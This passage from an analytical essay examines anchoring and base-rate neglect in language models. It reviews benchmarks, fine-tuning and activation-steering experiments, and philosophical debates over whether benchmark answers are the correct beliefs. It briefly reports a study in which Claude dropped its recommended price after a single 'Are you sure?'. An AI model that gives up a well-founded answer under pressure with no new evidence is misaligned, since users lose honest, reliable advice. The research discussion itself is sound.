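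There is conflicting evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Of the eleven models that Huang and colleagues tested, the two reasoning models showed anchoring on the fewest questions. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations where the seller tried to exploit it. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Comparing versions within one family isolates the effect of reasoning better, since Huang and colleagues' reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training. However, that comparison used only five anchoring questions.

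Asking models to restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five of these questions, which hints that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. However, the result was not statistically significant overall, and anchoring increased in one model, DeepSeek-V3.

Even if the argument holds for some models, it is a weak reason to leave anchoring uncorrected. It concerns the computation a model uses while answering. Training happens beforehand, and a model that has learned to give a random number no weight needs no extra steps to adjust away from it.

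### SynAnchors and expert hints

Huang and colleagues built a test set called SynAnchors, with 100 questions that DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people checked. Sixty use the two-step method of the wheel experiment. For instance, the first step is to answer whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and the second is to estimate the number. The other forty put an unrelated statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

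The researchers asked each question 100 times with each anchor, and for the second kind 100 times with and without the statement. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For an unrelated statement, the answers had to differ significantly and by more than 20% on average. Here are five of the eleven models:

| Model | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
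|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Across both kinds of question, the share anchored ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to about 61% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

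Two features of the measures make the results hard to interpret. The two-step questions give no indication that the number is random, so some movement towards it may be reasonable. Both measures also use absolute values, which discard the direction of the change. If the slot machine's 114 made a model lower its estimate of a pelican's weight from 10 kg to 7 kg, Huang and colleagues would count that as anchoring, although the answer moved away from the anchor. The last column therefore shows how easily irrelevant text disturbs a model, which is a broader weakness than anchoring.

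Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three GPT models on 62 questions with hints phrased as facts or expert opinions. Biased hints influenced the models' answers, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint was enough to prevent this. The stronger models stayed anchored, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding of less anchoring in stronger models.

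Part of the conflict may come from the source of the number. A strong model has good reason to ignore a number from a slot machine but consider one from an expert. Lou and Sun's experts were misleading, but a model given one expert opinion on a question it cannot answer has no way to know that. Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles, which treats the hints as evidence to balance rather than noise to remove.

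### The same number from two sources

A better test keeps the number the same and changes only its source. AnchorBench (Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) is a test set that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how they enter the prompt. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) goes further and presents the same numbers once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as the figure from a "reliable reference source".

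Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was always 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor the true answer divided by 1.5. Because the answers ranged from small to very large quantities, Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so that it measures ratios. Suppose the true answer is 1,200, which makes the anchors 1,800 and 800. If a model answers 1,300 after the high anchor and 1,100 after the low one, the index is

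ln(1,300 / 1,100) / ln(1,800 / 800) = 0.167 / 0.811 ≈ 0.21.

Jhang defines source selectivity as the index for the reliable source minus the index for random numbers. It measures how much a model distinguishes the reliable source from random numbers.

With random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 0.039. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, had an index of about 0.946, so its estimates shifted almost as much as the random numbers did. Jhang's preregistered tests found no significant effect of random numbers on Sonnet or GPT-OSS-120B. Jhang dropped the tests planned for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because a trial round showed that they could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

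Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, and averaged them. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's to 0.197, so a prompt that reduces anchoring in one model can increase it in another.

The experiment shows whether a model reacts to the source, but not whether it reacts by the right amount. The "reliable" source is always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knows the answer is right to ignore it. Without knowing how unsure a model was about each question, nobody can calculate how much weight it should have given the source.

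*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that anchoring depends heavily on what a model already knows. On well-known facts, GPT-OSS-120B had a median index of exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, which it could not know, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model practically returned the anchor. These extremes match the formula for the right weight, under which a model whose own error is close to zero should give the number no weight, and one that knows nothing should rely on it almost completely, provided the number carries any information. The paper accepts that using the only number available may be rational, and adds that people differ from the model mainly when they have partial knowledge and still lean on the anchor. To tell bias from good use of evidence in such cases, researchers would need questions with graded levels of knowledge, which this experiment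 did not include.

### Anchoring in code

The same question comes up when the anchor is program code. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022 that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, shifted its output towards code they placed in the prompt. They measured accuracy and found that the altered prompts made Codex solve fewer programming problems.

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that this is a bias. He counts a pattern in a model as a cognitive bias only if it would be one in a person. He argues that the defences philosophers and psychologists have offered for people's apparent biases, including anchoring, are at least as plausible for models.

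The same reasoning applies to a programmer completing a file. The functions already in it usually show which conventions to follow and often contain lines that the next function will need, so a programmer who borrows from them will save time and mostly be right. On this view, Codex treated the code in its prompt as coming from an informed source, like the librarian's number, and Jones and Steinhardt had chosen cases where the code was misleading.

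The defence is partly right, because a habit that works on most files will still fail on files selected to defeat it, and a fall in accuracy on those files does not prove irrationality. But the prompt also describes what the new function should do. Where that description clearly conflicts with the code above it, the code deserves little weight, and copying it would be a mistake for a person too. To settle the question, researchers would need a comparison like Jhang's, presenting the same code once as part of the project and once as a leftover from another project.

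### Attempts to train anchoring away

The experiments so far changed the prompt and left the model as it was. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, the method that adds a small number of new parameters. The training examples were each model's own unbiased conversations. The table compares this with their most successful prompt for two-step questions, which made the model set itself a standard for its answer before giving one:

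| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Index, two-step questions | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-step questions anchored | 38.3% | 38.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unrelated-number questions anchored | 29.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Index, two-step questions | 0.463 | 0.464 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-step questions anchored | 43.3% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
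| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated-number questions anchored | 35.0% | 27.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on the two-step questions. It helped a little on the questions with unrelated numbers, by no more than three questions. The prompt did better than fine-tuning on the two-step questions and worse on the ones with unrelated numbers.

This is a poor result for fine-tuning, and a surprising one given that Gao and colleagues achieved large changes in trend-chasing with the same method. The data may explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues had about 30,000 examples with calculated answers, while SynAnchors has 100 questions. One small experiment isn't enough to conclude that training against anchoring doesn't work.

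Changing a model's internal activity directly might also reduce anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traced which internal connections carry an anchor's influence in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did a similar analysis of Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions and found that the anchor's influence appeared in the network's early layers. A developer could try to weaken such connections, but a model presumably reads the librarian's number and the wheel's number through much the same ones, so weakening them would reduce the influence of both numbers.

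Fine-tuning carries the same danger if it succeeds. If every number in the training prompts is noise, the best policy in training is to ignore them all, and the model is never penalised for ignoring evidence. In the library example, a model that disregards the librarian is typically off by 10,000 books, while one that gives her the right weight is off by about 4,500. The model that disregards her would still look perfectly unbiased on a test set with only random anchors.

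### What a training set would need

A sound training set would present the same question and number with at least two different sources. For example, a question about a library might include the number 45,000, which comes from a random-number generator in one version and from the library's annual report in the other. Since nothing else differs, a model can do well on both only by using the information about the source.

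For training, the random numbers would have to be unrelated to the true answer. Jhang's design is fine for a test, but its "random" numbers are always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so a model trained on them would learn that numbers from a random generator are excellent evidence. It would also learn that the reliable source is never right. The source's numbers should instead be the true answer plus an error of a realistic size, small for an annual report and large for a passer-by.

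The questions should range from facts the model knows to quantities it can barely guess, so that it learns to rely on the source more when it knows less. Some prompts should leave the model to work out the source, as users often do when they paste in an old invoice or a rival's price list. Otherwise it may just learn to react to the word "random".

The training set needs separate examples of pressure without new evidence. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that a single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to abandon its recommended price for the one suggested earlier, even when the suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously. Repeating a number adds no evidence, so the target answer should not change.

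That leaves the choice of target. A developer could calculate the weighted average for each prompt, but would need the model's typical error on that kind of question, and an overconfident model cannot be trusted to report it. True answers avoid this problem. If a model gives the source a weight of w, its expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × (model's error)² + w² × (source's error)²,

which is lowest exactly at the right weight. A reward based on squared error would therefore push the model towards that weight over many questions, without anyone having to calculate it. As with share returns, the usual fine-tuning loss would be less suitable.

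To check the result, a developer should compare the index for each source with the weight that source deserves, because the difference between the two indices is not enough. A model with an index of 0.4 for random numbers and 0.8 for the librarian has the same source selectivity as one with 0 and 0.4. If the librarian deserves a weight of 0.8, the first model is still influenced by random numbers, while the second gives the librarian only half the weight it should.

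## Base-rate neglect and the choice of base rate

A base rate is another number that should affect the answers to some questions and not others. If a question gives the base rate and how the case was chosen, Bayes' rule determines how much weight the base rate should get, and current models mostly weight it correctly. If the model has to find the base rate itself, even people who know probability theory well can disagree about the answer.

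### The standard problem

Suppose 1% of the bottles from a factory have a hairline crack. A scanner flags 90% of the cracked bottles (its hit rate) and 10% of the sound ones (its false-positive rate). A worker picks a bottle at random, and the scanner flags it. The probability that it is cracked is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%.

Many people give a much higher answer, often close to the hit rate.

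The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. Of 10,000 bottles, 100 are cracked, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound bottles. That makes 1,080 flagged bottles, of which 90 are cracked, or 8.3% again. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people do better with problems in this form. This form also takes less arithmetic, because the counts already include the base rate.

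### Measuring neglect with a slope

One wrong answer doesn't show that someone neglected the base rate. Researchers therefore ask the same question with several base rates and measure how much the answers change. This is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), because Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log-odds of the answer = log-odds of the base rate + ln(hit rate / false-positive rate).

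For the scanner, the last term is always ln 9. If a researcher plots correct answers against base rates, both in log-odds, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the base rate gets too little weight, and a slope of 0 means that it gets none:

| Base rate | Bayes' rule (slope 1) | Half the right weight (slope 0.5) | No weight (slope 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 47.5% | 90% |
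| 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 85.5% | 90% |

A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee correct answers. If someone treats the scanner's flag as three times stronger evidence than it is, their slope is still 1, but they answer 21% in the first row. Researchers therefore also need to check the size of the errors.

### When the question gives all the numbers

In the same November 2026 paper as the anchoring experiment, Jhang also tested base rates, using 20 newly written scenarios so that models could not recall the answers. Each scenario appeared with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, given both as percentages and as counts out of 10,000. Half of the questions used the scanner's error rates, and the other half used a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

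GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two levels of reasoning) and Qwen3-8B (with reasoning switched off) all had slopes within 0.002 of 1 and average errors of at most 0.022 percentage points. Using natural frequencies made no difference, since there was almost no error to remove. In OptimismBench, the models' skew also disappeared on the control items that stated the rates. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, never gave the rational answer to the base-rate question that Bini and colleagues asked.

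Models can still fail when they answer without working through the problem. In a later test, Jhang put the numbers into short stories and asked for a single estimate. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasoned first, was off by 0.07 points on average. Four models that answered without reasoning were off by 11 points (Gemma 4 26B), 16 (GPT-4o-mini), 24 (Nemotron 3.5) and 26 (Qwen3-8B). Some questions used unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, but Qwen3-8B did even worse on the ordinary 0-to-100 scale, with an average error of 37 points.

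The same Qwen model had been almost perfect in the first experiment. A likely reason is that the first prompt asked for the probability on the last line of the answer, so the model could calculate first. In another of Jhang's tests, four models without reasoning were off by 5.1 points on average when they answered directly, and by 0.8 points when the prompt asked them to write out the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that current models without reasoning often picked the most likely hypothesis but gave it too much or too little probability, while with reasoning they came close to the exact posterior.

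So these models evidently know the rule, and their errors come mostly from not applying it.

### CogBias

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed, as it can in textbook problems. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of biases. The results below are for the whole judgement family, which includes base-rate questions, anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo.

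Their judgement score doesn't quite fit their definition, because it compares a model's answers to a prompt with a trigger for the bias and a prompt without one. A model that ignored the base rate equally in both would count as unbiased. The triggers moved the three models' answers by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. Prompts meant to reduce judgement biases made them worse.

The researchers then tried to reduce bias in Llama and Qwen by changing their internal states, without any training. They recorded each model's state after prompts that encouraged a rule of thumb and after prompts that questioned it. They subtracted a multiple of the average difference between the two from the model's state as it answered. This lowered the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%, depending on the family and the model. On 25 tests of other abilities, Llama lost less than one point on average, but Qwen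 lost 19 points with the setting that most reduced judgement biases.

It is doubtful that the method removed a specific bias. Random directions also reduced the bias score, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. For judgement biases, Qwen needed the strongest intervention the researchers tried, in the network's first layer. The method may therefore work partly by disrupting the model generally, so it responds less to anything in the prompt, including a base rate it should use.

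### When the model has to find the base rate

People who ask a model about a test result usually don't state a base rate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, in which the model must estimate how likely a patient is to have a condition and consider "the prior probability of the condition in the general population". The model has to supply that probability itself. The general population may also be the wrong group to use, because someone who sees a doctor about symptoms is more likely to be ill than a random member of the population.

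A test that uses the model's own base rate cannot show whether that rate is right. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude 67%. The researchers then told the models which of the two had recently performed surgery. Both models' new answers were close to those that Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates.

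In the United States, roughly 60% of doctors are men and roughly 90% of nurses are women. If a randomly chosen doctor and nurse are a man and a woman, the odds that the man is the doctor are (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.1) = 13.5, or a probability of 93%. Both models started far below 93%, and the comparison could not detect this because it only tests coherence.

### One person, several base rates

Often it isn't even clear which base rate to use. Anna is 62, has a parent with a certain disease, and has tested positive for it on a test with the same error rates as the bottle scanner. In her country, the disease affects 1% of all adults, 10% of people over 60, and 30% of people with an affected parent. Her chance of being ill is 8.3%, 50% or 79.4%, depending on which rate she starts from.

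Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn noted in the nineteenth century that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out "all adults" for Anna, but it doesn't settle which of the other two groups to use, because neither contains the other.

The obvious solution is to use the rate among people over 60 with an affected parent, but perhaps nobody has measured it, and it cannot be calculated from the 10% and the 30%. It could be above 30% if age and inheritance both add to the risk. It could also be below 10% if the inherited form nearly always appears before the age of 40, because someone who reaches 62 without symptoms then probably does not have it.

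Narrow groups also have the drawback of being small. In the tables of past cases that Sun and colleagues showed to language models, 50 cases had exactly three of the five features. There are ten possible sets of three features, so a new case with three features has only about five exact matches. The rate among all 50 cases is steadier, but the exact matches are more like the new case.

The choice of base rate can change which model looks better. Gemini 3.5 Flash's decisions scored slightly better than GPT-5.5's when measured against the broad group, but slightly worse when measured against exact matches. Both comparisons used the same answers from each model.

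The bottle problem has a single answer because the question specifies the group, includes all the rates and makes clear that the worker chose at random. In the Anna problem, a model that answers 8.3% and one that answers 79.4% may both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, so neither answer is evidence of base-rate neglect.

Some answers would still be evidence of base-rate neglect, such as an answer of 90%, which none of the three rates could justify. A researcher could also ask the question again and add that the disease is ten times rarer where Anna lives. The model's answer should then fall sharply, whichever group it started from. Like the slope, this test works without knowing the right base rate.

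### Koehler's critique

Psychologists had this dispute about people long before language models existed. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky had participants read short descriptions of men and judge how likely each was to be an engineer. They told one group that the descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. The two groups gave nearly the same answers.

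Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that researchers had overstated this fallacy. On his reading of the evidence, people almost always use base rates, how much they use them depends on the task, and base rates have more influence when people learn them implicitly. He also argued that few tasks fit the simple framework of textbook problems unambiguously, so a departure from the textbook answer often isn't clearly an error.

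Gigerenzer (1991) had gone further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that base-rate neglect and most other supposed errors do not violate probability theory. He relied partly on the distinction between a single case and a relative frequency. If probabilities are only long-run frequencies, there is no correct probability that Anna is ill. But Anna still has to decide about treatment, and a model that answers thousands of people like her produces a long-run frequency of right and wrong answers.

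Koehler's paper appeared with replies from other researchers. Cynthia Thomsen and Eugene Borgida, in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but overstated, and wanted to keep both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. A more radical reply, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), pointed out that the fallacy assumes a clear division between the base rate and information about the individual. Outside the laboratory there may be no such division, in which case the fallacy may be undefined. Anna's affected parent, for example, could count as either.

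*Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), the reply most relevant to training, distinguishes between being permitted to use a base rate as one's probability and being required to, and allows for cases where the right probability is indeterminate. Anna's doctor might be permitted to start from 10% without being required to, and the best available answer might be a range from 8% to 79%. The training methods described so far do not allow for such a range, because they compare the model's answer with one posterior or one outcome.

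In *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* (1997), a reply to later critics, Koehler proposed that researchers stop testing whether people use base rates in a Bayesian manner. For language models, that seems to go too far, because Jhang's problems have undisputed answers and a model that misses them by 37 points has made an error. Koehler's argument about the normative standard is much stronger for questions like Anna's, which are closer to what users ask.

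### Cases that were not drawn at random

A stated base rate can also be accurate but not apply to the case being judged. Suppose the worker scans a bottle because he has just dropped it, and 30% of dropped bottles crack. The factory's rate is still 1%, but it is right to ignore it here and use 30%, which raises the probability that the flagged bottle is cracked from 8.3% to 79.4%.

This affects the experiment with the engineers too. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that someone had drawn the descriptions at random, but the researchers had written them for the experiment. A participant who suspected this had a reason to give the stated numbers less weight. When Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves in 1988, the participants used the base rates more. Jhang avoided the problem by stating in every prompt that the selection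 was random.

People who ask a model about a test result are not a random sample of the population. Many took the test because they have symptoms or a sick relative, and they may not mention this. A model that starts from the rate in the general population will then underestimate their risk. It could ask why they took the test, but training it only to output a probability doesn't reward asking.

### Accurate rates that may be unfair to use

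A separate objection is that it can be wrong to judge an individual by a group's rate even when the rate is accurate and applies to the case. A visitor who assumes that a woman in scrubs is a nurse may usually be right, but a surgeon mistaken for a nurse can reasonably complain.

The main reply is that fairness should govern decisions and not estimates, because leaving out a relevant rate makes a probability less accurate. Society can instead restrict how people use the probability. European Union law, for example, bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even where their risks differ. This reply is less convincing when the estimate itself causes harm, as when a model tells a patient that the woman at the bedside is probably not the doctor.

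Vitali and Banaji found that models use base rates and also condemn people for using them. GPT-4o and Claude rated a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had, after the models had answered a similar question about a pilot and a flight attendant. On a scale from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1.

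The researchers call this hypocrisy, but the low accuracy rating, at least, may be right. In their first experiment, both models almost always gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If so, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the person's statement is false. The charge of hypocrisy fits better in another experiment, about a man and a woman who had both carved a pig. People other than butchers carve pigs, so the base rate matters, yet both models' responses still condemned the person who said that the man was more likely to be a butcher.

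### What training could correct

Textbook problems can teach a model to apply the formula. Jhang's results suggest this would mainly help models that answer without reasoning. Training on a Bayesian assistant's answers, as in the flight experiment, is similar because the researchers set the starting probabilities in advance. Neither teaches a model which group Anna belongs in. If every training problem stated a base rate that applies, a model could learn to use any rate it finds in the prompt, including the factory's 1% for a bottle that someone has dropped. A training set should therefore include problems in which the stated rate doesn't apply.

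Training on outcomes might teach the choice of base rate. Suppose that, among many patients like Anna who test positive, 60% turn out to be ill. The table shows how much each of her three candidate answers adds to the expected Brier score, compared with answering 60%:

| Base rate used | Answer | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 1% | 8.3% | 0.267 |
| People over 60, 10% | 50% | 0.010 |
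| People with an affected parent, 30% | 79.4% | 0.038 |

Training would push the model away from the rate for all adults and towards 60%, although nobody had specified which group was right. The training would need records of many patients who resemble Anna in the ways that matter, and those patients would have to be selected in the same way as the model's users. A model trained on hospital patients would learn their rates, which are too high for someone who took a test out of curiosity.

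No published experiment appears to have tested whether practice on textbook problems improves a model's choice of base rate, or whether training on outcomes improves its handling of stated rates. The nearest evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues' models applied some of what they had learned about flights to web shopping, but in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), models trained to imitate a Bayesian agent did not transfer their learning between three families of tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each subject and left transfer between subjects to future work. Their training did carry over to new penalties for wrong decisions and to a new option to defer, but neither requires choosing a base rate.

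A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on textbook problems and another on outcomes, then give both the same new cases in three versions. The first version states the group and its rate, the second names only the group, and the third gives only a description of the person. A model that fails the first version cannot apply the formula. One that passes the first but fails the other two doesn't know the rate, and one that fails only the third has trouble choosing the group. Scoring the third version would require recorded outcomes for many similar people, because no formula gives the correct answer.

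## Treating the benchmark as the correct belief

When researchers call an answer biased and train a model to give a different one, they rely on an argument they seldom write out:

1. The evidence supports one correct answer.
2. The benchmark computes that answer.
3. The model faces the same question as the benchmark, with the same evidence.
4. So a deviation from the benchmark is an error, and training it away improves what the model believes.

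The argument works well for the flagged bottle but badly for Anna's case, where several base rates are defensible. Most questions people ask a model are more like Anna's.

The argument rests on what the philosopher Edward Stein called the "Standard Picture", the view that to be rational is to reason by principles based on logic, probability theory and similar formal theories. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) write that this view is attractive because it provides fairly precise standards, fits the intuition that probability theory has something to do with how we ought to reason, and makes the norms apply to any possible thinker. That would include a language model, if it thinks. But Samuels and colleagues add that it is sometimes far from clear how to apply the formal theories to a particular case. Most of the objections below are about this application rather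 than probability theory itself.

### When evidence permits more than one answer

Two jurors can hear the same testimony and disagree about whether the defendant is guilty without either seeming unreasonable. Permissivism is the view that some evidence allows more than one rational response, and its denial is called uniqueness. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and LaFore give the example of palaeobiologists who have the same evidence but disagree about the purpose of the plates and spikes along Stegosaurus's spine. Some think they regulated the animal's temperature, others that they were for defence, and others that they helped the animals recognise each other.

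Critics object that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence allows someone either to believe a claim or to deny it, their choice between the two seems to have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. They could switch back and forth without learning anything new. Permissivists reply that evidence supports a conclusion only relative to a person's standards, such as how they weigh the risk of believing something false against the risk of missing something true. A common version of Bayesian theory also permits people to start from different priors.

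Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a prior of 50% and another gives it 20%. Both then learn of a finding that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first should say 67% and the second 33%. After ten independent findings of this kind, they should say 99.9% and 99.6%. So the choice of prior matters most when there is little evidence, which is often when people want a forecast.

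*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists three ways defenders of uniqueness can explain such disagreements: the two people don't really have the same evidence, one of them has made a mistake, or the evidence supports a single, imprecise attitude. If the last explanation is right, the one correct answer for Anna is a range.

Training also needs a strong version of uniqueness. Titelbaum and Kopec quote Richard Feldman's definition, on which evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim, and Roger White's, on which it justifies exactly one. If some questions have no justified probability, Feldman's version could still be true, but a developer would have no correct target for those questions.

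If permissivism is true, a developer can still pick one set of standards and train a model towards the answers that follow from them, as long as nobody calls every other answer an error. But permissivism does little to justify a model giving 61% on one run and 67% on the next, because the answer changes without new evidence or new standards.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Bayes' rule gives wrong answers if the probability model is wrong. Suppose five news sites report that a factory will close, and a program treats each report as twice as likely if the closure is coming than if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the program reaches 32 to 1, or 97%. But if all five sites copied the same agency story, they amount to one report, and the right answer is 67%. If the program's answer is the benchmark, a language model that noticed the identical wording and said 67% would be scored as 30 points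 too low, and training it towards the benchmark would make it overconfident.

David Thorstad's *Cognitive bias in large language models* discusses a 2023 study in which Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. One category, "no interaction", made up 85.2% of the data. Lin and Ng then replaced all the medical terms in the descriptions with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model would now guess each category 20% of the time, and counted any departure from 20% as bias. GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 46% to 98% of the time, depending on how many examples it had trained on.

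Thorstad replies that a model with no information about a case should use the base rate, which is about 85% for "no interaction". Training GPT-3 towards 20% would have taught it to neglect base rates. The 20% also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. If they had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, the "unbiased" share for "no interaction" would have been 50%. Thorstad adds that GPT-3, if anything, relied too little on what it had learned. That fits four of the five training sets, but with the set of 100 examples, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 98% of the time, well above the base rate.

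A benchmark that was correct during training can also become wrong later. Suppose 51.6% of new businesses survive for five years when a developer computes the targets, and a recession then lowers the share to 40%. A model that learned the old rate perfectly would now overestimate survival by almost 12 percentage points, and more training data from before the recession would not correct the error.

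The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks the formal theories apply much more narrowly than the Standard Picture implies. In *The rationality wars* (2024), which he presents as the view of a contestant in the debate, he draws on the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage regarded expected utility theory as a norm only for "small worlds", in which someone knows all the possible future states and all the consequences of each action. The flight task, with its 624 possible travellers, is a small world. A product launch isn't, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Chess has fixed rules, but neither people nor computers can calculate the best move. In situations like these last two, Gigerenzer judges a way of thinking by how well it works in its environment, which he calls ecological rationality. He argues that simple rules of thumb often work well there and that many supposed biases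 are useful.

Ignoring information can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose 60% of new firms in a certain town survive, compared with 50% nationally. Someone who always answers with the national rate is biased for this town, with a squared error of 0.01. Someone who uses the share of survivors among ten recent local firms is right on average, but the share in such a small sample varies by chance, so the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. The biased rule is more accurate on average when there are fewer than 24 local firms to learn from.

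A Bayesian would reply, correctly, that the best estimate combines the two rates, but the right weights depend on how much towns usually differ. If nobody knows that, the only way to find out which rule is better is to try both on new cases. Ecological rationality therefore fits training on realised outcomes better than training on computed posteriors.

### When the model answers a different question

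Sometimes the model has evidence that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose a bank's formula uses only income and debt, and gives one group of loan applicants a 12% chance of default. One in ten of them mentions in a letter that their employer is about to close. Those applicants default 40% of the time, and the rest about 9% of the time. If the model reads such a letter and predicts a 40% chance of default, its prediction is right, but it will be scored as 28 points too high against the formula. If the developer trains the model towards 12%, it will learn to ignore the letters. It would learn to use them if it were trained on actual defaults instead.

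People can also read the same words as two different questions. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and each has another value on the back. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". In logic, the answer is the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with something other than a two breaks the rule. Far fewer than 10% of people choose that pair, and many choose the ace and the two instead.

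Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the puzzle as a question about probabilities. They want to know whether every ace comes with a two, or whether aces have twos no more often than other cards do. Suppose both hypotheses are equally likely at first, and one card in 13 has an ace and one in 13 a two, apart from any extra twos that the rule requires. The uncertainty at the start is one bit, as for a fair coin toss. This is how much each card reduces it on average:

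| Card turned | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ace | 0.80 bits |
| Two | 0.18 bits |
| Seven | 0.04 bits |
| King | 0 |

The seven could disprove the rule, but it probably won't, because hardly any card has an ace on the back. On this reading, people who choose the ace and the two choose well.

In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of the puzzle to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. It made the logical choice at most about half the time, and in many versions at most 20% of the time. It often turned the card that corresponds to the two. After five rounds of practice on the logical answer, its choices became substantially more logical. Thorstad takes this as a sign that Chinchilla had treated the task as one about probability and could quickly learn to treat it as one about logic. If so, the practice changed how the model treated the task and did not correct an error.

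However, Chinchilla may simply have picked the cards that the rule mentions. A researcher could test this by telling the model that aces and twos are both very common. The seven would then be more informative than the two, so a model that reasons about probabilities should switch to the seven, while one that matches words would stay with the two.

### Choosing between standards

If logic and probability theory give different answers to the card puzzle, someone has to decide which one sets the standard. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reasoned that an answer is more likely to be right if people who understand the problem better tend to give it. Among American students, those with higher scores on a university admissions test more often gave the logical answer to the card puzzle, but overconfidence was almost unrelated to test scores. They also criticised defenders of human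 rationality who explain away every apparent error, comparing them to Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

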